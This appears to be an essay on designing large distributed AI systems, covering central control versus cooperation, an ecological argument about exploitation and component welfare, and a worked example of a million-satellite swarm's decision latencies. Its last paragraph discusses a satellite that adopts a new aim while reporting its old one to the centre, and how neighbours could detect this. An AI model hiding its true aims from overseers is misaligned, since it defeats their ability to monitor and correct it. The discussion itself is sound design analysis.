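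Some exploration needs little central direction because each part can tell whether it is making progress. Simon gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicked at its correct setting, about 500 would be enough. If each of these dials were at a different site, each site could find its own setting in about 50 attempts without sending a message.

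### Controlling the parts or cooperating with them

A designer also has to decide whether to control the parts or give them reasons to cooperate. Controlled parts need supervision, which gets slower with distance, while cooperating parts need to gain enough from membership to stay. The choice is also a moral one if the parts have interests of their own, and anyone who thinks they do will want a justification for controlling them.

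Goetz starts from a 2010 study by Elisa Thébault and Colin Fontaine, who compared networks of predators and prey with networks of flowers and pollinators. Predator networks lasted better when they were divided into small clusters with few links between them, and pollinator networks lasted better when many species shared partners. Goetz attributes the difference to how a third party affects an existing relationship. A second predator leaves less prey for the first, but a flower that gains another pollinator may become a better partner for those it already has.

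He then applies this to human society and AI. Employees usually have one employer, whereas consultants have many clients and earn more per hour. He takes this as a sign that employment is more exploitative than consulting. By the same reasoning, a strict hierarchy of AI parts would be more compatible with exploitation than a design in which agents bid for tasks, which would be more favourable to mutual benefit.

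Goetz cares about this because of a moral premise and a guess about consciousness. Most of the computation in a large AI would take place in small local units, partly because the speed of light delays communication between distant parts. He infers that most of its potential consciousness would be there too, and that designers should therefore consider the units' welfare. A reader who doubts that the units would be conscious can accept the ecological argument and still see no moral reason to prefer one design.

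The step from ecology to AI is also weak, as Goetz partly admits. The study shows that exploitation produces clustered networks, but not the reverse. A free agent with many partners can drop one that exploits it, but a component of an AI might be unable to. Commenters objected that medieval lords, whom Goetz had used as an example of tight hierarchy, were highly independent. When one asked how the study would classify a network whose members are linked only to a centre, he did not know. A compact core has roughly that shape, so his argument does not clearly apply to the form with the most control over its parts.

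Another commenter proposed a more useful test, which is to imagine the weaker party becoming slightly more intelligent. That party will want less of the relationship if it is being exploited, and more if both sides benefit. A designer could apply this test to the parts of a swarm without taking a view on their welfare. If smarter satellites would try to leave, the swarm will become less stable each time its builders make them smarter.

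### A worked example in orbit

Suppose a million satellites circle the Earth in low orbits, and a signal takes up to 140 milliseconds to travel from the centre to the furthest of them and back. The satellites have to respond to possible collisions within a millisecond, assign work within a second and revise their aims once a day.

| Decision | Deadline | Round trips that fit | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
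| Avoid a collision | 1 millisecond | 0.007 | The satellite itself |
| Assign work | 1 second | 7 | The centre |
| Revise aims | 1 day | 617,000 | The centre, after consulting everyone |

The centre cannot choose how a satellite should dodge. Two objects in low orbit can approach each other at up to 15 kilometres per second, so they would be 2.1 kilometres closer by the time a warning had gone to the centre and an order had come back. A satellite could consult only neighbours within 150 kilometres, and only if they answered instantly. (No satellite can move far in a millisecond, so the deadline is for choosing a manoeuvre and starting it.)

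The centre could still handle much of the collision avoidance in advance. It could plan orbits days ahead to keep known objects apart, and it could set a rule for unexpected encounters, such as having the satellite with the lower serial number climb while the other descends. Both satellites could then act immediately without exchanging messages.

A central planner can assign work. It queries each satellite about what it could do, collects the answers and sends out orders, which takes three crossings, or 210 milliseconds. An auction would need the same three crossings, so neither a planner nor a market has an advantage in delay. If every satellite sends a kilobyte, the answers come to 8 gigabits, which a 10-terabit link can carry in less than a millisecond. With a billion satellites, the answers would take 0.8 seconds, and the planner would narrowly miss its deadline even if it could decide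 instantly. It would then need several links, or regional coordinators to summarise the answers.

The centre would give orders based on information up to 140 milliseconds old, so satellites would have to be allowed to refuse jobs they could no longer do. They would also need a way to share out work if the centre failed. The ten seconds Spanner allows for replacing a lost leader would be ten times the one-second deadline here.

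The centre could make the daily revision of aims itself, because a day leaves time for hundreds of thousands of signal round trips, but the satellites might not obey it. A satellite that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 2,700 years' worth of thinking between revisions. The centre could ask every satellite once a second for a copy of its stored aims, which would reveal errors in the record, but a satellite that had adopted a new aim could keep sending the old one. Neighbours within 300 kilometres would be more likely to catch it, because they could see within a millisecond what it was actually doing.
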